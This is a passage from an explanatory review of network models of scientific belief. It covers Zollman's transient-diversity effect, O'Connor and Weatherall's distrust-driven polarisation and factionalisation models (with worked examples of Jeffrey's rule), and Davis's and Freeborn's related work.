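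The effect may be important even if it is limited to hard problems, because researchers usually settle easy questions quickly, so the ones they are still arguing about are more likely to be hard. Its practical importance depends on why the problem is hard. If the two treatments are nearly identical, a mistake matters little. At success rates of .5 and .501, for example, choosing the worse treatment means one fewer recovery per thousand patients. The effect matters more when the difference is larger but there are few researchers and their studies are small, as with some rare diseases.

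Difficulty may not be enough to produce the effect, though. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja make Zollman's 2010 model more realistic by changing how theories succeed, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on. They report that the effect then fails to appear even in some typical cases of difficult inquiry, and that the effect of connectedness on a community's efficiency depends heavily on the context. They therefore think it unwarranted to apply Zollman's result to a real field without showing that the field resembles the conditions under which the effect reliably occurs.

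The case for telling scientists to share less is weak. The mechanism behind the effect is easier to defend, because it requires only that people stop testing options they think are worse and that the same discouraging results reach all of them. Where both conditions hold, a community should be wary of dropping an option because of early evidence, however its members communicate.

### Why sparse networks delay agreement but do not prevent it

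Agents in a sparse network can take so long to agree that they look permanently divided. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) describes simulations with 64 agents, 64 tests per round and B at .501. Among the communities that reached the truth, complete networks took 419 rounds on average and cycles took 109,127, about 260 times as long.

An agent on a cycle sees at most three batches of results per round, including their own, while an agent on a complete network can see up to 64. This would explain a factor of about 21 in the delay. Much of the remaining delay probably arises because an agent who uses A, and whose neighbours also use A, learns nothing about B until a neighbour switches. Belief in B therefore has to spread around the cycle from one agent to the next.

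The delay depends on more than density. Stars of 64 agents have almost the same density as cycles but took only 68,818 rounds on average. Networks in which a few agents attract many of the links took 119,976 rounds, longer than the cycles.

In *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, Grim, Singer and colleagues studied a different kind of model, in which agents search a range of possible answers for the best one. In that model, the time to consensus roughly tracked the average number of links separating two agents, but the chance of finding the best answer did not. Distance cannot fully explain the delays in the bandit model, because agents in the networks with a few well-linked members took longer to agree than agents on a cycle, even though they are closer together on average.

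None of these delays amounts to a permanent split. While some agents use A and others use B, a connected network always links at least one A user to a B user. O'Connor and Weatherall note that agents in the basic model treat a neighbour's results exactly like their own, so the linked A user eventually switches to B unless the B users switch to A first.

How long this takes depends on how much better B is. Suppose the A user has a credence of .01 and a single neighbour who keeps testing B. If B succeeds 60% of the time, the A user will switch after seeing 12 more successes than failures, which takes about 60 tests on average. If B's success rate is .501, the A user needs to see about 1,150 more successes than failures, which takes about 575,000 tests. At ten tests a round, switching takes about six rounds in the first case and 57,500 in the second. Someone who watched the slower community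 for a thousand rounds could easily conclude that it had polarised permanently.

The same reasoning applies to communities with very few links between groups. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) uses a "clumpy" network, in which a single link joins two complete networks. Suppose one group has given up on B and the other is still using it. Only one member of the sceptical group sees the other group's results. Once those results persuade that member to try B, the rest of the group sees the new results and, unless they are unlucky, starts using B too. The division would become permanent if the link were removed or if the linked sceptic stopped believing the other group's results.

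## Adding distrust of people with different beliefs

In the basic model, a sceptic who keeps hearing from someone testing B is eventually persuaded, because agents give every report full weight. In O'Connor and Weatherall's version, agents trust a colleague's results less the further apart their credences are, and may ignore them altogether. Everyone still sends every result to everyone else. One can also picture the model as a network whose links grow stronger or weaker as beliefs change, so two groups can stop influencing each other while still receiving each other's results.

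### Jeffrey's rule

Bayes' rule treats evidence as certain, so it has no place for a report that might be wrong. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall explain it with two colleagues, Ian and Jill. Ian tells Jill what he observed, but she does not fully trust how he gathers data. She works out what she would believe if the result were genuine and what she would believe if it were not, then averages the two according to how likely she thinks each possibility is:

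P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H | not-E) × P_f(not-E)

- H is the hypothesis that B is better than A.
- E is the result that Ian reports, and not-E means that he observed something else.
- P_i is Jill's credence before the report, and P_f is her credence after it.
- P_i(H | E) is the credence in H that Bayes' rule would give her if she were certain of E, and P_i(H | not-E) is the one it would give her if she were certain that E did not occur.

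If Jill is certain of E, the second term of the sum is zero and Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Otherwise she needs a value for P_f(E), her credence that Ian saw what he reported. *Ignorance in Social Networks* points out that the rule doesn't supply this value, so the modeller has to choose it.

### Two ways for trust to fall

O'Connor and Weatherall calculate P_f(E) from the distance d between the two agents' credences and the distrust multiplier m, which sets how fast trust falls with distance. In one version of the model, agents ignore people whose beliefs are too far from their own:

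P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P_i(E))

Here P_i(E) is how probable Jill thought the result was before Ian reported it, and "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. If Ian and Jill have the same credence, d is 0 and she treats his result as certain. Agents are at distance 0 from themselves, so they always trust their own results completely. As d × m rises to 1, P_f(E) falls to P_i(E), at which point Ian's report has no effect on Jill.

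In the other version, agents who disagree strongly enough move away from what the evidence supports, which is called anti-updating:

P_f(E) = max(0, 1 − d × m × (1 − P_i(E)))

The two versions are identical until d × m reaches 1. Above 1, the report makes Jill think the result is less likely than she did before. "Max" picks the larger number, which keeps the probability from becoming negative.

Suppose m is 2 and Jill gave the result a probability of .75 in advance. At a distance of .25, her credence that it occurred rises to .875. At a distance of .5, it stays at .75. At a distance of 1, it stays at .75 if she ignores Ian but falls to .5 if she anti-updates. Weatherall and O'Connor explain that the factor 1 − P_i(E) keeps a result that Jill thought very probable from becoming highly improbable just because someone shared it.

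For agents who ignore distant colleagues, a little algebra turns the two formulas into one:

new credence = old credence + (1 − d × m) × (Bayesian credence − old credence)

The Bayesian credence is the one Jill would reach if she trusted Ian completely, and d × m is capped at 1. This makes d × m the share of the Bayesian change that Jill discards. *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, which describes a Python replication of Weatherall and O'Connor's model, uses this simpler rule. Without the cap, the equation also holds for anti-updating until P_f(E) reaches zero.

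### Two agents, worked through

O'Connor and Weatherall give an example in which one agent, Ian, has a credence of .6 and the other, Jill, has a credence of .3. B succeeds 60% of the time. Ian tests it ten times and sees seven successes, which raises his credence to .88, just as it did for the doctor in the basic model. If Jill trusted him completely, her credence would rise to .68.

Suppose m is 2. The distance between them is .3, so Jill discards .6 of the change and keeps .4. Her credence rises by .4 × .38, to about .45.

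Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer in more steps. Exactly seven successes in ten has a probability of about .21 if B is better and .04 if it is worse, so Jill gave this result a probability of about .09 in advance. After Ian's report, her credence that it happened is 1 − .6 × .91, or about .46. Her credence in H would be .68 if it happened and .26 if it did not, and the weighted average is about .45.

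Ian then tests B again and gets the same result. Jill's credence is now .43 away from his, so she changes it by only 14% of the Bayesian amount. The table shows her new credence and what would have happened if m had been 3.

| Distrust | Jill after the first report | Jill after the second | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | .45 | .50 | She starts testing B herself |
| m = 3, ignoring | .34 | .34 | She no longer listens to Ian |
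| m = 3, anti-updating | .34 | .30 | Further good results push her further away |

O'Connor and Weatherall use the example to show how gaps in belief and trust can widen together. Their figures after the first report, .88 and .45, correspond to an m of 2. But at that level of distrust, the gaps need not last. A second identical report raises Jill's credence to .503, just enough for her to try B, and she fully trusts her own results.

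With m at 3, Jill keeps only a tenth of the first change and reaches .34. Ian's credence is now .55 away from hers, so she ignores him, as she does anyone more than a third away. His second result raises his credence to .97. She will listen to him again only if it falls to about .67, which would take at least eight more failures than successes. The chance of that ever happening is at most about 4%.

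Under anti-updating, the same distance reduces P_f(E) to zero. Jill becomes certain that Ian did not see seven successes, and her credence falls to .30.

Distrust can also make the same pair of reports move two people in opposite directions. Suppose an agent at .55 sees three successes in ten and an agent at .9 sees seven in ten. For Bayesians who trusted both, the reports would cancel out. With m at 2, a listener at .45 mostly believes the first agent and falls to about .24, while a listener at .85 mostly believes the second and rises to about .91. In the basic model, the community could not stay split because everyone's log odds moved by the same amount, which is no longer true once agents distrust each other.

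### When a split becomes permanent

The permanent outcome depends on whether sceptics still listen to people who have become convinced. A convinced agent has a credence very close to 1, so a sceptic with credence c is at a distance of about 1 − c. The sceptic ignores the convinced agent when

m × (1 − c) ≥ 1, or equivalently c ≤ 1 − 1/m

Since c is above 0, 1 − c is below 1, and the condition can hold only if m is greater than 1.

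| m | Sceptics beyond the reach of convinced agents |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | None |
| 1.1 | Those with credences up to about .09 |
| 1.5 | Those with credences up to about .33 |
| 2 or more | Everyone below .5 |

When m is greater than 2, the condition also covers some agents with credences above .5. These agents are not stuck, because they test B themselves and learn from their own results.

A sceptic who meets the condition at the start may still be persuaded, because the believers are not yet fully convinced and so their beliefs are closer to the sceptic's. Each good result makes the sceptics more confident, but it also moves the believers towards certainty. The outcome depends on whether the sceptics are persuaded before the gap grows too wide for them to trust the believers' evidence.

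A small difference in Ian's results can determine whether Jill starts testing B or stops updating on his reports. With m at 2, two reports of seven successes in ten were enough to get her testing B. Suppose Ian instead sees six successes in ten every time, the expected result for B. Jill's credence rises from .3 to .38, .42 and then .43. By then Ian's is .94, more than .5 above hers, so she ignores his later reports. She stays at .43 while he becomes certain, although every report she heard favoured B.

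Stronger evidence can persuade Jill before Ian's belief moves too far from hers. If B succeeded 80% of the time and Ian saw eight successes in ten, his first report alone would take Jill to .58. With m at 3, though, the same report would take her only to .37, and Ian would be almost certain, too far from her for his later reports to persuade her.

### What the simulations showed

O'Connor and Weatherall varied the distrust multiplier m from 0 to 3, along with the size of the community, the number of tests per round and B's success rate. They ran 1,000 simulations on complete networks for each combination of settings. A run ended when the community had agreed or split permanently, and they counted a community as split even if only one agent held out.

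When agents ignored distant colleagues, 50% of all runs ended in polarisation, 40% in true consensus and 10% in false consensus. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen. They are averages over values of m at which polarisation is impossible and values at which it is nearly inevitable, so they are not estimates of how often real communities split.

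Polarisation became much more common as m rose, though raising m above 3 made little further difference. It was also slightly more common in larger communities, which are more likely to include at least one person who stays sceptical. It was less common when B was clearly better, but almost every community still polarised once trust was low enough.

Distrust slows agreement even when it cannot prevent it. When m was 1, communities always agreed in the end, but on average they took two to three times as long as communities with no distrust. At this value, the share of the Bayesian change that a sceptic accepts from a convinced colleague equals the sceptic's own credence, so a sceptic with a credence of .1 accepts only a tenth of it. If the colleague keeps seeing seven successes in ten, this sceptic needs six reports to pass .5, while a fully trusting one would need two. *Ignorance in Social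 Networks* also found that, in variations on the model, discounting neighbours' evidence made agents slower to reach the truth.

In the meantime, the community may look polarised, with some agents above .99 and others below .5. O'Connor and Weatherall call this transient polarisation. They acknowledge that it could have similar benefits to Zollman's transient diversity, since it preserves different views for longer, but they do not study these benefits.

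The average share of agents who ended up wrong also grew with m. When m is just above 1, only agents who are nearly certain that B is worse can remain sceptical, but at higher values agents with moderate doubts can too. These sceptics ignore the colleagues whose results would correct them, because only agents who favour B are testing it.

Without anti-updating, sceptics settle at a range of credences, like Jill at .43, but with it the convinced agents' results keep pushing sceptics' credences down until they are below .01. Anti-updating also made polarisation slightly more common and usually left more agents with the false belief, because the most confident believers drove away some moderates who might have been persuaded by their own results or a moderate colleague's. In a few settings it gave slightly better outcomes on average, usually in small communities, where chance plays a larger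 part.

### How much depends on the formula

O'Connor and Weatherall describe their two trust functions as arbitrary. They also tried a logistic (S-shaped) curve and an exponential one, and found the same general pattern. The important factor was whether there was some distance beyond which a report no longer raised an agent's credence that the result had occurred.

If a sceptic always gives a convinced colleague's reports at least a small fixed weight, the results will eventually raise the sceptic's credence above .5, as they do in the basic model. A permanent split therefore requires the colleague's influence to fall to zero or below.

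Few real people give an opponent's data exactly zero weight, but a very small weight can have nearly the same effect. The exact zero matters for proving that a split is permanent, but much less for explaining a dispute that has lasted thirty years. O'Connor and Weatherall consider a curve on which influence shrinks quickly as beliefs grow further apart but never disappears. Permanent polarisation is then impossible, but agreement takes so long that a split may be stable in practice. With the steepest S-shaped curve they tried (m = 20), adjusted in this way, a sceptic at .1 would accept about 0.03% of the change that a convinced colleague's report should produce.

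*Ignorance in Social Networks* suggests that agents could discount reports according to how often people in their network tell the truth, or according to the speaker's social group, instead of by distance in belief. Group membership may be easier to observe than a colleague's exact credence, which O'Connor and Weatherall's agents always know.

The order in which an agent hears reports can also matter. Suppose Jill is at .3, m is 2, and two colleagues have results for her. One is at .6 and saw seven successes in ten, and the other is at .9 and saw nine in ten. If she hears the colleague at .6 first, she rises to .45, which is just close enough to .9 for her to listen to the other colleague. She then rises to .51 and starts testing B. If she hears the colleague at .9 first, she ignores that report, rises to .45 after hearing the other one, and keeps using A.

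This example assumes that Jill recalculates the distances after each report. If the modeller fixes them at the start of the round, Jill ignores the confident colleague regardless of the order. Even then, the order can change the result slightly when several partly trusted reports arrive together. In the earlier example with listeners at .45 and .85, reversing the two reports changes each final credence by one or two percentage points.

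Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in, and the order in which a doctor opens her emails seems irrelevant to whether a treatment works. The order effect is therefore evidence that these agents are not fully rational. But it does not explain the polarisation. Jill got stuck at .43 while hearing only one report per round, from one colleague, so the order of reports within a round could not have affected her.

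Anti-updating also depends on how one describes the evidence. Jill's credence fell from .34 to .30 when she rejected the claim that Ian saw exactly seven successes in ten. If Ian had instead reported the full sequence of successes and failures, a Bayesian who trusted him would have learned exactly as much about B. But any particular sequence was very improbable to begin with, so ruling it out would tell Jill almost nothing, and she would stay at .34. The version in which agents ignore distant colleagues is better for judging whether distrust can divide a community, because its result depends only on the likelihood ratio and so doesn't have this problem.

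### Is it reasonable to judge sources by their beliefs?

O'Connor and Weatherall defend their agents' heuristic as justifiable, if not fully rational, because scientists cannot observe a colleague's reliability directly. They can check whether the colleague has reached the right answers before, but they have only their own views to judge which answers are right. Weatherall and O'Connor add that it would be irresponsible to update on evidence from known quacks.

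Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, call this heuristic "affinity bias" because it depends on the source of the evidence rather than its content. It also differs from confirmation bias, in which people accept evidence because it fits what they already believe. Jill discounts Ian's bad results with B just as heavily as his good ones. In practice, the two biases can be hard to tell apart because only people who favour B test it, and B is better, so most of the evidence a sceptic ignores goes against her own view.

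O'Connor and Weatherall's everyday example makes the heuristic look more reasonable than it is in their model. They imagine an Uncle Matt who claims to have documents proving that Hillary Clinton had 46 journalists killed. You take his documents less seriously because he also thinks quartz in the ground improves the alignment of your aura. Your doubts about Matt come from a different subject, but in the one-question model, Jill distrusts Ian's data on B solely because he thinks B is better, which is the point his data are supposed to help settle.

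Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, give a more careful account of when disagreement should reduce trust. Their agents use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs about a hypothesis and each source's reliability at the same time. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Before any report arrives, an agent's view of the hypothesis doesn't affect how much they trust the source.

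Suppose Jill has a credence of .2 in a hypothesis and a credence of .5 that a source is reliable. An unreliable source would report in favour of the hypothesis half the time. When the source reports in its favour, Jill is surprised, so her credence that the source is reliable falls from .5 to about .29. But her credence in the hypothesis still rises, from .2 to about .43. She can reasonably use her existing beliefs to question the source without disregarding its report.

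In this model, conflicting reports from different sources can move two people's credences in the hypothesis in opposite directions if the two people trust the sources differently to begin with, though a single report never can. Henderson and Gebharter imagine two jurors with credences of .75 and .25 that a defendant is guilty. One source supplies evidence of guilt and another evidence of innocence. The first juror gives the first source a 60% chance of being reliable and the second source a 40% chance, and the second juror does the reverse. With the paper's other settings, the first juror's credence rises to about .87 and the second's falls to about .20. If each juror trusted the two sources equally, their credences would move in the same direction.

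This may describe the Lyme dispute better than distance in belief alone. The two camps give reasons for their distrust, such as industry influence or quackery, and some of those reasons could be true or false regardless of the facts about chronic Lyme. But each camp's view of the disease may also make it more willing to believe such accusations.

O'Connor and Weatherall point out that one could derive their trust functions from Bayes' rule by giving Jill suitable beliefs about when Ian would report a result. In the example, with m at 2, Jill's response to Ian's first report makes sense if she thinks he is about eight times as likely to report seven successes when he saw them as when he did not, which seems reasonably cautious. To ignore him completely, she would have to think he is just as likely to report them whether or not he saw them, which would make his reports worthless as evidence.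 When she anti-updates and becomes certain that he did not see seven successes, she must think he would never report them if he had.

The first attitude might be fair towards a stranger with a strange result. The other two are much harder to justify towards a colleague whose only known fault is disagreeing about B. They are also hard to correct, because the agents keep no record of whether a colleague's past reports were accurate. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) models agents who learn from experience whom to trust, gradually giving more weight to peers who outperform them. Jill could do something similar by trying B a few times and comparing her results with Ian's, but the sceptics in the polarisation model never test B, so they never find out that he was right.

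Philosophers disagree about whether ideal Bayesians could polarise through distrust. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that under standard Bayesian assumptions, predictable polarisation must be irrational, however people distribute their trust. A Bayesian's current credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. If an anti-updater has noticed that Ian's reports usually favour B, she can predict that his next report will probably lower her credence, and a Bayesian who could predict that would have lowered it already. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but only if some of the standard assumptions are given up.

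Erik Olsson, whose 2013 model was the closest forerunner of this one, argues in *Why Bayesian agents polarize* that even ideal Bayesians can end up seriously divided on the same evidence when they allow that a source may be systematically biased. The two positions are compatible, since people can end up far apart without having been able to predict which way they would go. But neither position supports distrusting someone merely for holding a different credence.

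So the heuristic is justifiable as a starting point, because it is reasonable to be more cautious about data from someone who seems to have gone wrong, especially when there is no better way to judge them. But a permanent split in this model depends on agents treating that person's data as worthless indefinitely without ever checking, which is not reasonable.

### Whether good reasoners can make a bad group

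O'Connor and Weatherall present their result as an example of the broader idea that what makes sense for an individual can be bad for a group. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks study this idea mathematically in *The Independence Thesis*. The thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals.

They use a network model like Bala and Goyal's, but let each scientist follow any rule for choosing what to try next. A rule succeeds in isolation if the probability that a scientist working alone chooses the best action approaches 1 over time. A set of rules succeeds as a group if the same is true of every scientist in a connected network where the scientists use all of those rules and no others.

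One example shows how a rule that works for an individual can fail in a group. A scientist usually takes the action that has done best so far but sometimes tries one at random. A scientist working alone experiments in this way with probability 1/n in round n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on is infinite, so the experiments never stop and eventually reveal the best action. Now suppose scientists experiment less when colleagues supply more of the evidence, and the probability falls to 1/n² with one neighbour. These probabilities add up to less than two, so both scientists may stop experimenting while they are still using a worse action.

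The argument for the other half of the thesis imagines scientists who each have a favourite theory. Each one usually works on whichever theory has done best so far, but returns to the favourite from time to time. A scientist working alone in this way may never give a better theory a chance. In a community where every theory has a supporter, somebody keeps testing the best one, and the good results gradually persuade everyone else.

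Individual and group rationality are not completely independent, however. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that a group succeeds if every member uses a rule that would succeed in any network, whatever the other people in it were doing. Whether individual and group rationality diverge therefore depends on what counts as rational. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) accept that the two can diverge in theory, but doubt many real-world claims that irrational individuals make up a rational group. They argue that in some of these cases, a closer look shows people cooperating.

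O'Connor and Weatherall's result is an imperfect example of the first half of the thesis, because the distrustful sceptics harm themselves as well as the group. In a clear example, following the rule would benefit each person but harm the group. Every report in the model is honest, so a sceptic who trusted the convinced agents would usually end up with a more accurate belief and a better treatment to offer. In the 2025 lecture *Polarization and Factionalization*, Weatherall acknowledges that the model puts its agents in a very good position to learn, and that mistrust can help when some sources are unreliable. The agents' caution looks sensible because they do not know how reliable their colleagues are, but in the model it does harm because those colleagues are trustworthy.

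## Giving agents several questions at once

In practice, people who disagree on one question often disagree on others too. In the United States, people who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses little risk, though evidence about one has no bearing on the other. Weatherall adds that beliefs about climate change go together with beliefs about evolution. This pattern is called factionalisation, which means polarisation on several questions at once, where a person's view on one question helps to predict their view on another. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) lists names that other fields use for much the same thing, including "issue alignment" and "constraint".

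One common explanation is that the beliefs in a bundle share a source. The cognitive scientist George Lakoff argues that American conservatives picture government as a strict father and progressives picture it as a nurturing parent, and that their views on taxation, gun control and the environment follow from these pictures. Other researchers point to personality traits such as authoritarianism. Weatherall and O'Connor accept that such common causes probably matter, but doubt that they explain every bundle. A libertarian outlook, for example, might make someone sceptical of research that supports regulating emissions or guns, but it would not make them afraid of legal marijuana.

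Their alternative builds on a 1997 model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which neighbouring cultures copy traits from each other. The more traits two cultures already share, the more likely they are to copy another, and cultures with nothing in common never influence each other. Traits end up correlated within regions, and Axelrod warned against assuming that correlated traits naturally belong together. But no trait in his model is truer than another. Weatherall and O'Connor wanted to know whether beliefs could become correlated in the same way among agents who test them and share the evidence.

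### Trust based on two beliefs

Each agent in their model faces two separate bandit problems and has a credence about each. The only other change from the single-question model is that the distance d, which sets how much agents discount a report, now depends on both beliefs:

d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are one agent's credences that B is better on the first and second questions, and y₁ and y₂ are the other agent's. The formula gives the straight-line distance between two points on a square. It ranges from 0, for agents who agree exactly, to about 1.41, for agents at opposite corners. With three questions the square becomes a cube and the maximum is about 1.73.

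Suppose the first question is about a new treatment for morning sickness and the second is about one for back pain. Jill and Ann both have a credence of .45 that the new morning sickness treatment is better than the old one, but for back pain Jill's credence is .2 and Ann's is .9. Two colleagues, Ian and Bob, both have a credence of .6 for morning sickness, but Ian shares Jill's credence for back pain and Bob shares Ann's.

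As before, the morning sickness treatment has a success rate of either .6 or .4. Ian and Bob each try it on ten patients. Ian sees seven successes and Bob sees three. If everyone trusted everyone, the two reports would cancel out. But when m is 2, agents ignore anyone at a distance of .5 or more. Jill is .15 from Ian and about .72 from Bob, so she listens only to Ian, and her credence rises to .70. Ann listens only to Bob, and her credence falls to .23. Jill and Ann began with the same opinion of the treatment, but now only Jill will test it.

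Their views on morning sickness now line up with their views on back pain only because of whom each of them listened to. If Ian had got Bob's results and Bob had got Ian's, Jill and Ann would each have taken the opposite view on morning sickness. If trust had depended on morning sickness alone, the two women would have treated both reports alike and continued to agree.

Jill trusts Bob less than she would in the single-question model. She trusts Ian no more, since a second question can only add to the distance between two people. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that measuring distance this way is a choice. If agents judged each other by whichever belief they were closest on, Jill would listen to Bob as well, and extra questions would give people more chances to find common ground.

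The formula also counts every question equally. *When minor issues matter* (2026) describes a model of opinions, with no evidence involved, in which some issues count for more than others when people decide whom to get on with. Adding a single trivial issue could destabilise an existing consensus or split, so the way agents weigh their disagreements may affect the outcome a great deal.

### How often factions form

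Weatherall and O'Connor ran 1,024 simulations for each combination of settings, again on complete networks. When m is small, communities usually reach the truth on both questions. As m rises, some communities agree on one question and split on the other, and at high values of m they almost always split on both. Weatherall and O'Connor plot these frequencies against m for particular settings but give no overall rate.

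For a given m, splits are more common than in the single-question model because agents can be further apart. With one question, every agent keeps some influence over every other as long as m is at most 1. With two questions the limit is 1/√2, or about .71, and with three, by the same reasoning, it is about .58.

To measure how closely the two sets of beliefs are related, Weatherall and O'Connor record whether each agent ended up right or wrong on each question and calculate the correlation between the two lists. They drop the minus sign from any negative correlation, because a community has two factions whether half the agents are right on both questions and half are wrong on both, or each half is right on a different question.

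Small groups can look factional by chance under this measure. If six agents split three against three on two unrelated questions, the average absolute correlation is .4. For twenty agents split evenly, it is about .17. Weatherall and O'Connor therefore compare their results with a baseline in which agents face the same two problems but decide how much to trust each other on each one separately. Correlation was above the baseline at every setting they tried. It was also higher with three questions, though usually by less.

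The correlation is strongest at moderate levels of distrust. Suppose m is 1 and agents ignore distant colleagues. Two agents who disagree about the first question but hold the same credence on the second are always less than 1 apart, so one can still persuade the other. Only agents who also differ on the second question can stay divided, so lasting splits on the two questions tend to coincide. When m is 2, a gap of .5 on either question is enough for agents to ignore each other. The community can then split into four groups, one for each combination of answers.

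Weatherall and O'Connor count these four camps as factions too, since each has its own combination of beliefs and distrusts the rest. But if the camps are about the same size, you can't predict someone's answer to one question from their answer to the other. Very strong distrust therefore produces more division, but it does not explain why unrelated beliefs go together, which was the question they started with.

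### A new question in a divided community

Weatherall and O'Connor also simulated communities that had already polarised. Half the agents were certain of the truth on the first question and half were certain of the opposite. All of them then began investigating a second question, starting from random credences about it. Their example is a public that has split over vaccines and begins to hear about genetically modified crops.

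Members of opposite camps are at least 1 apart, whatever they think about the new question. If m is 1, the camps ignore each other completely and each has to investigate alone. In a community of six, with three agents in each camp, there is a one in eight chance that everyone in a given camp starts out below .5 on the new question, so that none of them ever tests B. The chance that this happens in exactly one camp is about 22%. If the other camp then learns that B is better, the two camps will permanently disagree about the new question as well as the old one. In the single-question model, all six agents would eventually have agreed at this value of m.

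In the simulations, the community split over the new question more often as m rose, and anti-updating always made a split more likely. For every value of m, the new division matched the old one more closely than expected from the baseline. The camp that ended up with the true belief varied from run to run.

Since the agents never change their minds about the first question, their answer to it need not represent a belief. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that it could stand for party membership or race. People who distrust evidence from outside their group could then come to disagree with the other group about almost anything, even if the subject has no connection to their group's values.

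Distrust also makes the agents less accurate. In the communities that were already divided, this was mainly because a larger share of agents ended up mistaken, rather than because more communities agreed on the wrong answer. When distrust was mild, a split usually left only a minority mistaken, but as m rose that share approached half. However, accuracy improved slightly as m went from 0 to about .71. Distrust at that level slows learning without dividing anyone permanently, so it probably helps in the same way as a sparse network.

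### Davis's replication

Weatherall and O'Connor's paper did not seem to include source code, so the programmer Zack M. Davis rebuilt the model in Python and published the code with *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*. In the run he illustrates, 200 agents consider three questions over 20 rounds, with 50 tests a round, B succeeding 51% of the time and m set to 2. Some agents reached the truth on all three questions. The others ended up in groups that were each wrong on at least one question, and they did not trust the better-informed agents because their beliefs were too far apart.

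Davis's simulation is a useful check that the mechanism works as described, but it is weaker evidence for the correlation. He did not compare his agents with a baseline, and his plot shows eight colours because he set the clustering program to find eight groups. An m of 2 is also in the range where strong distrust tends to scatter agents across many combinations of answers.

Davis rejects Weatherall and O'Connor's view that the agents' updating rule is defensible for an individual but harmful for the community. He argues that the rule only makes sense if people with different beliefs produce misleading evidence, which is false in the model. On his view, the agents go wrong simply because their trust in each other does not match how trustworthy they are.

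The criticism is stronger here than for a single question. If Bob is wrong about back pain, Jill has some reason to doubt his judgement in general, but no particular reason to think he miscounts patients with morning sickness. She could reasonably discount his report a little, but when m is 2 she discards it completely.

People seem to carry trust over from one subject to another. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that participants thought politically like-minded people were better at unrelated tasks, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate.

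### When the questions are related

Weatherall and O'Connor's agents treat their questions as unrelated, and their factions come entirely from distrust. Freeborn's *Rational Factionalization for Agents with Probabilistically Related Beliefs* (2024) instead models agents who treat the questions as related and never have to decide whom to trust. They are ideal Bayesians who all receive the same evidence. They agree on how the hypotheses bear on each other and on how probable the evidence is under each combination of hypotheses, and differ only in their starting credences.

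In one of Freeborn's examples, agents are unsure whether the air pressure is low and whether a barometer is reliable. A reliable barometer gives a "low" reading 90% of the time when the pressure is low and 10% of the time when it is not. An unreliable one does the reverse, so an agent who is confident that the barometer is unreliable should take a "low" reading as evidence that the pressure is not low.

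The table shows how four agents with different starting credences would respond to a single "low" reading.

| Low pressure, before | Reliable barometer, before | Low pressure, after | Reliable barometer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| .7 | .7 | .82 | .82 |
| .3 | .3 | .18 | .18 |
| .7 | .3 | .55 | .45 |
| .3 | .7 | .45 | .55 |

At the start, an agent's credence about the pressure is unrelated to their credence about the barometer. After one reading, the correlation between the two is .96, and the credences on each question are slightly more spread out. (Freeborn's text describes the two beliefs as moving in opposite directions, but with his probabilities this happens only to agents who start with one credence above .5 and the other below it, like the last two in the table, and even their two credences end up closer together.) When Freeborn simulated 40 agents with 20 pieces of evidence about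 the reading, the agents formed two clusters.

He suggests that trust in scientific institutions could similarly connect beliefs about climate change and vaccines. People who think the institutions are reliable will accept their reports on both subjects, and people who think they are unreliable may reject both.

### Why Freeborn's agents converge or factionalise

Freeborn considers three ways a population's beliefs could change as it learns. They could converge, spread out in every direction, which he calls general divergence, or spread out while becoming correlated, which is factionalisation. He argues that rational agents in his model should never expect general divergence.

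He measures the disagreement between two agents in two ways, both using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The marginal divergence compares only their separate credences in each hypothesis. The joint divergence compares everything they believe, including how probable they think each combination of hypotheses is. Averaged over all pairs of agents, these give his definitions:

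| Outcome | Marginal divergence | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Falls | (Not part of the definition) |
| General divergence | Rises | Rises or stays the same |
| Factionalisation | Rises | Falls |

The proof depends on a rule for splitting up a closely related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

joint divergence now = disagreement about what the evidence will be + expected joint divergence after seeing it

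Neither term on the right can be negative, so the expected divergence after seeing the evidence cannot be greater than the divergence now, and it is smaller if the agents disagreed about what the evidence would be. The same holds for the Jensen–Shannon version. So if the agents' separate credences move apart while their joint divergence falls, the result counts as factionalisation by definition.

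The four agents in the barometer example fit this pattern. Their average marginal divergence rises from about .105 to .136, while their average joint divergence falls from .105 to .096. They have moved apart on each question, but their beliefs about the two questions taken together have become slightly more alike. All four now think it likely that either the pressure is low and the barometer works, or neither is true.

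The result concerns what agents should expect, and Freeborn notes that surprising evidence can still produce general divergence. The result can also fail for a particular pair of agents. The first two agents in the table both thought a "low" reading was 56% likely. That reading raises the joint divergence between them from .15 to .24, whereas a "high" reading would have lowered it to .03. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is .15, so these agents had no reason to expect their joint divergence to change.

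A fall in joint divergence also does not guarantee that any two beliefs will be strongly correlated. In a larger example with five related hypotheses, Freeborn's agents divided into four clusters, one for each combination of answers to two of the hypotheses. As with the four camps in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, an agent's answer to one may then be a poor guide to their answer to the other.

Freeborn's factions last only as long as the evidence leaves some question unsettled. More readings from the same barometer could drive his agents further apart, but a pressure measurement they all trusted would bring them together. Weatherall and O'Connor's sceptics are harder to bring to agreement, because they ignore existing evidence that would settle the question.

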